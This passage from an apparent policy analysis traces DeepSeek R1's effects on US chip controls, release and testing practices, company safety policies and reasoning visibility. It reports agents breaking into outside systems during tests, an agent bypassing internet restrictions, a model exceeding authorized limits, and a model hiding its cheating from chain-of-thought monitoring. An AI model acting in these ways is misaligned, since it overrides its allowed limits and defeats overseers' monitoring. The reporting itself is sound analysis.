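Tracking Chinese developers as their chip supply changes would provide better evidence. If shortages produce enough new ideas to make up for the lost computing power, companies that lose chips should keep releasing models on schedule. So far, leading Chinese developers have gone to great trouble to get more American chips, which suggests that efficiency hasn't replaced the need for computing power. An analysis cited in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* found signs that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories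 had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These are newer than anything DeepSeek was said to have in 2025, and Chinese companies can get them only by renting or smuggling.

A separate test of Nvidia's theory is whether China keeps buying American chips when it can. The results after 2025 were not encouraging for Nvidia.

### Five decisions

| Decision | Date | Direction | Main pressures apart from R1 |
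|---|---|---|---|
| License requirement for the H20 | April 2025 | Tighter | Worries about Chinese supercomputers |
| Withdrawal of the diffusion rule | May 2025 | Looser | Complaints from companies and allies |
| Renewed H20 sales | July–August 2025 | Looser | Trade talks, Huawei |
| H200 sales | From December 2025 | Looser | Trade truce, Huawei, revenue |
| Limits on remote computing | November 2026 | Tighter | Chip-diversion scandal |

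Of the chip controls, R1 is most likely to have affected the H20 license. The H20 is weak at training but good at inference (running a model to produce answers). Reasoning models need a lot of inference because they write long answers, and the reinforcement learning behind R1 also required the model to produce huge numbers of attempts. Amodei thought the H20 could have helped with R1, even though it was unsuitable for training V3, and wanted it banned. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the government to stop more than 1.3 million H20s from going to ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies. OpenAI's o1 had already shown the value of inference in September 2024, but R1 showed that a Chinese company could take advantage of it.

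The government imposed the requirement in a private letter to Nvidia on 9 April, so it published no rule that might have cited DeepSeek. Nvidia disclosed that officials had mentioned the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. NYU's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying* notes that the requirement could cost the company $5.5 billion.

On 16 April, the leaders of the House committee on competition with China wrote to Nvidia about DeepSeek's possible use of its chips, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). In a report on DeepSeek, the committee also recommended stronger controls and rewards for people who report violations. The letter didn't cause the government's decision, which came a week earlier, but soon after the market fall the same leaders had asked the White House to consider tighter chip controls.

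On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the AI diffusion rule and told its officials not to enforce it, two days before companies had to comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS said the rule would burden American companies and insult countries in the middle tier, and did not give DeepSeek as a reason. Trump was visiting Saudi Arabia, a middle-tier country, that day.

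R1 made one purpose of the AI Diffusion Rule look less realistic, since the United States could hardly ration access to advanced AI when anyone could download a model close to o1 in performance. But the Trump administration had other reasons to scrap this complicated Biden policy. Scrapping it also removed limits on chips in countries such as Malaysia, where Chinese companies were renting them.

**Renewed H20 sales.** In July Nvidia said the government had promised it licenses to sell the H20, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed from China. He also wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, a stronger version of Nvidia's own argument. R1 was no less impressive in July than in April, but the state of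 the trade talks and Nvidia's influence in the White House had changed.

**H200 sales.** Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. He had agreed a trade truce with Xi less than six weeks earlier. The official rule followed on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse a license with a case-by-case review. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000, and sets several conditions:

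- Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers.
- The sales may not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.
- The buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorized remote users.

BIS justified the rule by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI and the need to preserve technological superiority. It did not mention DeepSeek, Huawei or the trade talks in the preamble.

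*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimated that maximum H200 sales would increase China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 level. But China effectively blocked H200 imports to encourage companies to buy domestic chips, according to *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* in the Hindustan Times.

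China's government was willing to accept a shortage to become less dependent, which counts against Nvidia's theory. Supporters of the theory could answer that American restrictions had made it willing. However, the Asia Society points out that China had pursued self-sufficiency in semiconductors since 2014, long before the chip controls. The controls may still have strengthened that policy.

### Renting chips abroad

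Chinese companies that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in other countries. The 2023 rule prohibited exporting chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether that included renting out the chips' computing power to one. BIS had advised that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

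Before R1, experts were already worried about Chinese companies renting access to chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded when the diffusion rule came out, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis called Chinese companies' use of new data centers in Malaysia a significant red flag. In January 2026, the same month that BIS eased restrictions on H200 sales, the House voted 369–22 for a bill to regulate remote access, but the Senate didn't vote on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described the eased restrictions and the House bill as mixed signals about U.S. aims.

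BIS restricted Chinese companies' rental of chips abroad on 16 November 2026. Companies now need a license to supply chips to a foreign data center that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is only about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the diffusion rule. Operators that already provide these services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. BIS now says the 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, which will probably surprise many companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

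A scandal was the immediate cause of the new rule. Leaks in November suggested that the Commerce Department had stalled an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of supplying Chinese customers with American computing power, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. The Treasury and the National Security Council then wrote the rule and had BIS issue it, days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Trade talks had helped loosen the controls in 2025, but they didn't prevent this tighter rule. R1 may have made lawmakers more alert to loopholes, but the rule came almost two years later, after the release of several stronger Chinese models.

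ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provided about a fifth of China's AI computing, and a third of its computing suitable for training the most advanced models. That third is equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s, which implies a total of about 3.6 million for training such models. If this is right, China had already obtained computing on the scale Amodei wanted to prevent, though many companies shared it. He could reply that he had called for well-enforced controls, which the United States didn't have.

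The rule's effect will also depend on enforcement. ChinaTalk calculates that each additional 10% of rented computing that the rule stops would delay China's growth in frontier computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028. BIS would have to stop roughly half of that rented computing to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. It could fall short if it interprets an exemption for recommendation systems broadly, or if companies hide their Chinese customers.

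Early reports suggest that Chinese developers can't easily make up for the loss through efficiency. Tencent's president expected slower training and later model updates. Lin cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said its major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing. Zhipu's next model was also late, but Reuters reported the delay just a week after the rule took effect, so it must have begun for other reasons. The smaller companies, including DeepSeek, are the most exposed because they have no other profitable business to support them.

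Some people who favor tough controls still think renting chips should continue. *Jensen Out, MATCH Act In?*, by Schneider, Patel and Nanos, covers the case for renting as a "kill switch", since an American company can cut off a rented chip but can't recover one it has sold. Patel would rather restrict the equipment China needs to make its own chips. In 2025, Amodei similarly considered renting a less urgent concern than chip sales, though he noted that a customer keeps any model it has trained.

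### Rhodium's two scenarios

In a December 2026 paper, Rhodium Group compares the total computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In its transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent from large American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, the US government stops smuggling and unapproved renting and withdraws the H200 licenses. Each scenario has two versions for 2030, depending on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

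| | American advantage in 2027 | 2030, slow Chinese expansion | 2030, fast Chinese expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would double the American advantage in computing power in 2027, from 6 times China's to 12 times. This is plausible only if enforcement is nearly perfect. The Institute for Progress estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its computing power from renting and another fifth from smuggled chips. Eliminating both entirely would multiply the American advantage by about 1.8, and the H200 restrictions would account for the rest of the doubling.

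The figures for 2030 depend on whether controls affect Chinese production. If they don't, strict enforcement always leaves the United States further ahead. But Nvidia argues that controls make China expand faster. If strict enforcement led to fast expansion and the transactional policy led to slow expansion, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. The strict policy would still give the United States a much larger advantage in 2027.

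How much that temporary advantage matters depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls think models may soon build their successors without human help, which could give the leading country a decisive advantage. They also argue that the United States can safely slow its own development only if it slows China at the same time, an argument that builds on Amodei's 2025 reply about racing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive for most of this period, and other opponents of tighter controls expect self-improvement to be another step in ordinary progress. On that view, a few years of extra computing matter less than who supplies China in the long run.

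Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between strict controls and sales, because Trump's advisers disagree and the administration fears Chinese retaliation. China would continue to replace American chips, while the United States would get neither the full delay from controls nor the full income and influence from sales.

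## Did American developers release sooner or test less?

On the evening of Monday 27 January 2025 (28 January UTC), hours after the market fall, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that R1 was "an impressive model" and that "we will pull up some releases", meaning that OpenAI would bring them forward. He didn't name the releases. According to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*, he added that OpenAI was "mostly" excited to continue with its research roadmap.

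Releasing a model earlier doesn't necessarily make it less safe. A company that has finished its tests and launches in January instead of March loses only some preparation time. The risk increases if the company gains those weeks by testing for fewer days or skipping the most demanding tests. It can also publish its test results after the launch, too late for outsiders to object before the public has the model. In his post, Altman discussed release dates and didn't suggest that OpenAI would do any of this.

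### o3-mini

OpenAI released o3-mini, a small and relatively cheap reasoning model, on Friday 31 January. The company had set that date well before R1 came out, although the release looked like a response to DeepSeek and Axios linked the two in its headline, *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3 and o3-mini, invites outside safety testers, and plans to launch o3-mini around the end of January |
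| 4 January 2025 | Outside testers start trying to break a near-final version |
| 17 January | Altman says the model is final and about two weeks from launch |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 23 January | Altman says free users will get o3-mini |
| 27 January | Altman promises to "pull up some releases" |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini and its safety report |

Quartz reported OpenAI's plan to launch o3-mini in December, and NDTV's *OpenAI Finalizes 'o3 mini' Reasoning AI Model Version, To Launch It Soon* repeated it three days before R1's release. Altman's estimate of two weeks from 17 January matches the actual launch date, 31 January. R1 may have stopped the launch from slipping into February, as software launches often do, but there's no sign that OpenAI brought it forward.

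The testing also started before R1. In the safety report for o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) describes a public contest, run with the security company Gray Swan, in which people tried to trick the near-final model into giving harmful answers. On average, 3.6% of attacks succeeded, about the same as for the older o1-mini (3.7%) but nearly twice the rate for the full o1 (1.9%). OpenAI also rated o3-mini a "medium" risk overall, the highest rating its rules allowed for a release. It was the first OpenAI model to reach medium for autonomy, mainly because it was better at programming and research engineering. OpenAI had chosen its launch date before it could have known about R1, though a cautious company might have wanted more time with such a model.

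Free access is more likely to have been a response to R1. OpenAI had previously kept its reasoning models for paying customers, while anyone could use R1 for free in DeepSeek's app. TechRadar's *ChatGPT o3-mini will be free for all* (2025) reproduces Altman's announcement of 23 January, three days after R1's release and four days before the market fall. OpenAI's managers could have noticed a free competitor to o1 before the market reacted. They might have planned the offer anyway, since o3-mini was cheap to run, but no public announcement of free access from before R1's release has come to light.

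The day before the launch, OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, told CNBC that the company's mission was "to make sure the U.S. wins this race". That mission can't explain the launch date, which OpenAI had chosen in December. R1 more visibly affected OpenAI's thinking about openness, including how much of o3-mini's reasoning to show and whether to release open-weight models. On the second question, Altman said the company was "on the wrong side of history", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025).

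### Other releases in early 2025

OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web for several minutes and writes a report with citations, on 2 February, six days after Altman's post. OpenAI had given no public launch date for it, so it's a better candidate than o3-mini for a release that Altman moved forward. Without an earlier date, though, outsiders can't tell whether it came early. OpenAI couldn't have built the product in six days, so R1 can have affected only the last stage of the work.

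The full o3 model came later than planned. In December, Altman had said it would follow o3-mini "shortly after". In February he said that OpenAI would not release it separately, and in April he changed his mind. OpenAI released it on 16 April, 75 days after o3-mini. If OpenAI was hurrying its releases because of DeepSeek, its strongest reasoning model should have been one of the first it released sooner.

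Other American developers also released major models that spring:

- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 3 on 17 February. Musk had predicted it for the end of 2024.
- Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, without having announced a date in advance.
- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, also without an announced date.
- Meta released the first Llama 4 models on 5 April. Zuckerberg had said the smaller ones would come early in the year.

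The pace of releases was already high before R1, so four big releases in seven weeks do not by themselves show that developers rushed. In December 2024 alone, OpenAI released the full o1, Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta released Llama 3.3. The two companies with known target dates for their 2025 models did not release them early.

A competitor's release can also delay a company's own. Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* reported that DeepSeek's announcement had alarmed Meta. An alarmed company might release a model sooner, or it might hold back one that now looks mediocre and try to improve it. R1 would have caused both reactions, but launch dates would show the first as acceleration and the second as delay.

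### Testing time at OpenAI

The best evidence that an American developer tested less is a Financial Times report of 10 April 2025. Eight people, including OpenAI staff and outside testers, told the newspaper they had "just days" for evaluations that used to take several months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports six months of testing for GPT-4 in 2023 and days for o3. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

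Accounts from eight people with direct experience are good evidence that some testers had much less time, but not that R1 was the reason. The Decoder and City AM both name Google, Meta and xAI, all American companies, as the rivals OpenAI was trying to keep up with.

The six-month figure is also from nearly two years before R1, so the reduction could have happened at any point in between. At least some of it came before R1. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week before launching the model that May. OpenAI was therefore already under enough pressure to cut testing time eight months before DeepSeek released R1.

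Tests also got shorter for a technical reason. GPT-4 was a new and much larger model, and learning what it could do took a long time. Reinforcement learning lets a company improve an existing model without repeating the most expensive stage of training, so new versions come out more often. If OpenAI had spent six months testing each one, it would still have been testing the first when the second and third were ready. That makes long tests inconvenient, but it doesn't make short ones sufficient, and o3 was a big enough advance to need more than a routine check.

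Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that automated tests had helped the company find a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is a reasonable answer to concerns about the length of testing, because a program can send a model thousands of dangerous questions overnight, so a week of testing in 2025 could include more tests than a week in 2023.

But some complaints, including one about fine-tuning, concerned the depth of testing, where automation helps less. A determined attacker might train a model further on specialist material, so in the most demanding tests, testers do the same and then measure how much more dangerous the model has become. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had promised such tests for misuse such as biological weapons but had run them only on older, weaker models. OpenAI answered that no standard required them and that it documented what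 it did.

The o3-mini report partly supports OpenAI. Testers used versions of the model that hadn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests, so it couldn't look safer than it was simply by refusing. OpenAI says it also used custom training "where relevant", but that phrase is too vague to show whether testers gave o3-mini the specialist training that an attacker might.

Another complaint was that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", versions from before the end of training, and then released something different. OpenAI disclosed that the outside attempts to break o3-mini and two studies of its ability to persuade people used a near-final version. It ran all other tests on the final model and described the differences between the two versions as small. That seems acceptable if the differences were small, but outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for it.

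On 15 April, five days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI made automated tests a requirement for every model covered by its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Slower studies, such as trials with human experts, became optional, and an internal safety group could request them when it wanted more evidence. OpenAI gave the faster pace of releases as a reason. It also stopped treating persuasion as a risk that could block a launch, because it thought persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). Less than three months earlier, OpenAI had rated o3-mini medium risk for persuasion.

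OpenAI probably tested each model for less time in 2025 than in 2023, and perhaps less deeply. R1 could have added to the pressure to release quickly, but the trend began before R1's release, and the rivals people named were American.

### Late and missing safety reports

Developers usually describe their tests in a model card, which OpenAI calls a system card. In July 2023 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and three other companies promised the White House that they would publish such reports for all significant new models, but they didn't always do so on time.

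| Model | First release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 31 January 2025 | Same day |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 24 February 2025 | Same day |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No system card |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | August 2025 |

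Google explained the delay in publishing its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the model's first release experimental. But members of the public were already using the model, and the label did not reduce any danger it posed. When Google published the report, outside experts complained that it contained few details about safety tests.

OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a system card because it wasn't a frontier model. A day after releasing it, the company promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to "continue to publish" its findings "with each frontier model release". Its examples of having done so include GPT-4o (reported on about three months after launch) and deep research (about three weeks after).

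A company that publishes its test report late may have finished the tests on time and been slow to write them up. Either way, nobody outside the company can check the work in time to affect the launch.

The pattern doesn't suggest that R1 was the cause either, and differences between the companies seem to matter more than the date. The longest delay in the table, for GPT-4o, came before R1. Anthropic published on time a month after R1's release, although it had the same Chinese competitor as everyone else. xAI had not regularly published detailed safety reports before R1, so R1 could not have interrupted that practice.

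### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also contains a new clause about competitors. Suppose another developer releases a model that could help cause severe harm, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that kind of danger. It must first confirm that this has really happened, and it accepted three further conditions:

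- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must announce it publicly.
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

OpenAI put the clause under the heading "Marginal risk", meaning the extra risk that one company adds to what already exists. If 100 people wanted a model's help with a biological weapon, OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95 of them, and no other model could help, five would get help. If a rival then released an equally capable model whose safeguards stopped only 20, all 100 could try that one and 80 would get help. OpenAI's strict safeguards would then prevent much less harm, but they would still annoy legitimate researchers and cost money.

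The reasoning is valid, but the conditions don't limit OpenAI much when a rival is careless. In the example, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 25 people and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that it had hardly increased overall risk, because most of the people it no longer stopped could already get help elsewhere. OpenAI's leaders would decide whether that was true, with oversight from a committee of its board. The announcement would at least let outsiders dispute their decision.

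An open-weight model would be the clearest trigger, because users can remove its safeguards and its developer can't withdraw the copies they've downloaded. This makes DeepSeek an obvious candidate. R1 answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons, and OpenAI published the clause less than three months after R1's release. OpenAI said it updated the framework partly because more laboratories were producing frontier models.

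But the clause doesn't name a company or country, and it would also apply to an American developer such as xAI or Meta. R1 couldn't have triggered it, since even Anthropic didn't think the model's capabilities were dangerous enough.

The idea was also older than R1. In 2023 METR, a research group that helped devise this kind of company safety policy, suggested including an exception for cases where less careful rivals pushed ahead. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a footnote allowing the company to lower its required safeguards in such a case. OpenAI might have borrowed the exception even without R1, although R1 made the situation it covers easier to imagine.

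### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures couldn't keep up, as quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with measures Anthropic would take regardless of what other developers did, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

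An appendix lists what Anthropic still promises in relation to its competitors. The first two promises concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay development and release until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
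| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safeguards | Match or exceed those safeguards, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic did not promise to delay if a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, which is the most likely situation.

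If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model partly because others are doing the same, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that reason plays a major role, its board and a separate trust that oversees the company must approve the decision. These requirements make a bad decision more visible but don't prevent it.

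Anthropic's main justification, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, is a collective action problem: if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their influence and ability to do useful safety research on the strongest models. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

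Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It often couldn't tell from tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Some of the security needed for later models might also be impossible without government help. American politics had also turned toward competitiveness and growth, with little federal interest in safety.

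Supporters of the change add that if admitting a model was dangerous meant stopping work for months or years, as under the old promise, staff would be under great pressure to convince themselves that it wasn't. This is a real problem with strict promises, but it's also an argument for having someone outside the company judge the danger.

Critics can reply that a promise to pause matters most when competitors don't make one, because that is when keeping it puts a company at a disadvantage. Every company can truthfully cite its competitors as a reason not to pause. Anthropic gave up its promise before it was tested, and admitted that the situation it feared, in which careful companies stopped while others rushed on, had "not yet arisen".

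Anthropic didn't say whether it was worried about American or Chinese competitors, but the American ones matter more for its promise about having a lead. The best Chinese models have usually been months behind, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been much closer to each other. A Chinese company would determine whether Anthropic's lead was significant only if Anthropic were already well ahead of OpenAI and Google.

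Anthropic's promise to match strong safeguards applies only if every close competitor has them. Even if OpenAI, Google and xAI all adopted excellent safeguards, a single Chinese developer with a highly capable model and poor protections would release Anthropic from its promise.

If R1 influenced the new policy, it probably did so indirectly, through the political climate that Anthropic gave as one of its reasons. That climate had other causes too, and the difficulty of testing models had nothing to do with DeepSeek.

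### The pauses of 2026

The policies allowed both companies to take competitors into account but did not require either to continue its work. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought it should. Within months, both companies had stopped some of their work.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into the systems of three organizations during badly configured tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training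 for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. This time it paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorized to do in internal tests.

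American companies paused soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which is evidence that competition with China didn't make it impossible for them to slow down. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is especially good evidence, because OpenAI gave up a planned release after its own tests went badly.

The August pauses were small, however. Two weeks is a minor part of a lead of several months, and OpenAI stopped only certain kinds of training. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached its highest level since January 2025. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses.

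The companies had strong reasons to stop even without a general preference for caution. Their models had broken into other organizations' computers, which brought legal risk, angry victims and, in OpenAI's case, a Senate investigation. A company may pause after an embarrassing accident and still refuse to spend an extra month looking for a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone. The complaints about OpenAI's testing in 2025 were about this kind of search.

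Several companies were slowing down at once, which probably also helped. On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, but said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Each American company therefore had less reason to fear that its closest rivals would take advantage of a pause. OpenAI paused again even though no Chinese developer had joined them.

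## Did R1 change how openly models and their reasoning are shared?

Anyone could read R1's chain of thought and download its weights. OpenAI allowed neither with o1. Within three weeks of R1's release, OpenAI showed users more of its models' reasoning, and within seven months it released open-weight models. But it kept the weights and unedited reasoning of its best models private.

### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

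When OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, users saw only a model-written summary of its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives three reasons for hiding the full chain: user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the model.

Monitoring a model's chain of thought might reveal that it is planning to manipulate a user, but only if the model writes the plan down. If the developer trains the model to keep its reasoning presentable, the model may learn to stop writing such plans down without giving them up. So OpenAI wanted to avoid such training, but it also didn't want users to read reasoning that the model hadn't been trained to keep presentable.

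In March 2025, OpenAI's researchers found evidence that training a model's reasoning can make it harder to monitor. When they penalized a model for writing in its reasoning about cheating on programming tasks, it kept cheating but mentioned it less. DeepSeek trained R1 to make its reasoning readable, but that probably harms monitoring much less than penalizing a model for admitting bad intentions.

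OpenAI also cited "competitive advantage" as a reason for hiding o1's chain of thought. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals training on its work. A chain of thought is excellent training data because it gives another model the steps as well as the answer.

### What OpenAI changed in February 2025

Google's experimental model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking displayed its reasoning in December 2024, before R1 was released, but OpenAI credited R1 when it promised to show more of its own models' reasoning. On 31 January 2025, a Reddit user asked whether OpenAI would show all of its models' thinking. Altman promised a more detailed version soon, with "credit to r1 for updating us", in a reply reproduced on the blog of the headset brand VIVE. Few American executives have so plainly attributed a product decision to R1.

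On 6 February, OpenAI began showing users a much fuller account of the reasoning of o3-mini, which it had released the week before, but it still withheld the original text. OpenAI told TechRadar (*OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*) that the model reviewed its raw chain of thought, removed anything unsafe, simplified complex ideas and could translate the result into the user's language. Some users complained that this was still a summary.

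OpenAI told journalists that it withheld the rest because the raw text was hard to understand. But Kevin Weil, its chief product officer, wrote on Reddit that showing everything "leads to competitive distillation" (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*). Weil's explanation is more convincing, because OpenAI could have offered the raw text alongside the summary if readability had been the only problem.

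TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3's reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found o1 slightly better than R1 at handling messy web data, but preferred R1 because its visible reasoning made its mistakes traceable. In one failed experiment, that reasoning showed that the fault lay in the software fetching the data, not in the model. After the update, o3-mini's reasoning could be followed in the same way as it picked seven companies out of a cluttered file of share prices and calculated a portfolio's value.

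### The return to summaries

Other American developers had to make the same choice, and R1 didn't push them all toward showing more.

| Date | Model | What users could see |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | A short summary |
| December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | The full reasoning |
| January 2025 | R1 (DeepSeek) | The full reasoning |
| February 2025 | o3-mini after the update (OpenAI) | A longer, edited version |
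| February 2025 | Grok 3 (xAI) | Reasoning with parts obscured |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | The full reasoning |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | A summary in place of the full reasoning |
| May 2025 | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | A summary of longer reasoning |

Musk said at Grok 3's launch that xAI was obscuring some of the reasoning so that nobody could immediately copy the model. Google described its switch to summaries as an improvement in presentation. Its *Gemini 2.5* announcement says the summaries organize the model's raw thoughts under headers with the key details. According to VentureBeat, Google product manager Logan Kilpatrick told users that the change was "purely cosmetic" and that very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app.

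Developers who built software on Gemini were furious, and one complained about having to guess why the model had failed. Replying in the forum thread *Massive Regression*, Google acknowledged that developers had good uses for the raw thoughts. It also pointed to a new feature that lets a program pass the model's reasoning, in encrypted form, from one step of a task to the next. The encryption suggests that Google cared about more than neat presentation, because developers can use the encrypted reasoning but can't read it or train on it.

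Subbarao Kambhampati, who had refereed the R1 paper for *Nature*, told VentureBeat that rivals could use a model's raw reasoning for distillation, but he doubted that users lost much when companies hid it. He said that R1 had produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" on a simple planning problem, and that text that looks like reasoning may not explain how a model reached its answer.

In April 2025, Anthropic tested whether a model's visible chain of thought shows what influenced its answer. Its researchers added hints to questions. When a model used a hint, its chain of thought mentioned the hint 39% of the time for R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A visible chain of thought can help a programmer find a fault, as it did for the TechTalks reviewer, but it does not reliably show everything that influenced the model.

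R1 led OpenAI to show more of its models' reasoning. It also gave developers a reason to show less, because DeepSeek's success made distillation by Chinese companies a much more prominent fear. By mid-2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had adopted roughly the same approach, providing summaries of reasoning that were more informative than o1's but no general access to the original text.

### The dispute over distillation

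Distillation is normal when a company uses its own models or has permission, and R1's license gives everyone that permission. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

In January 2025, when OpenAI first voiced its suspicions about R1, David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge from OpenAI's models, but he published none of it. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a more specific accusation in February 2026, when it told the House committee on competition with China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs.

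Anthropic published far more detail that month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers for reinforcement learning, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
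| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision and use of software tools |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and coordination of software tools |

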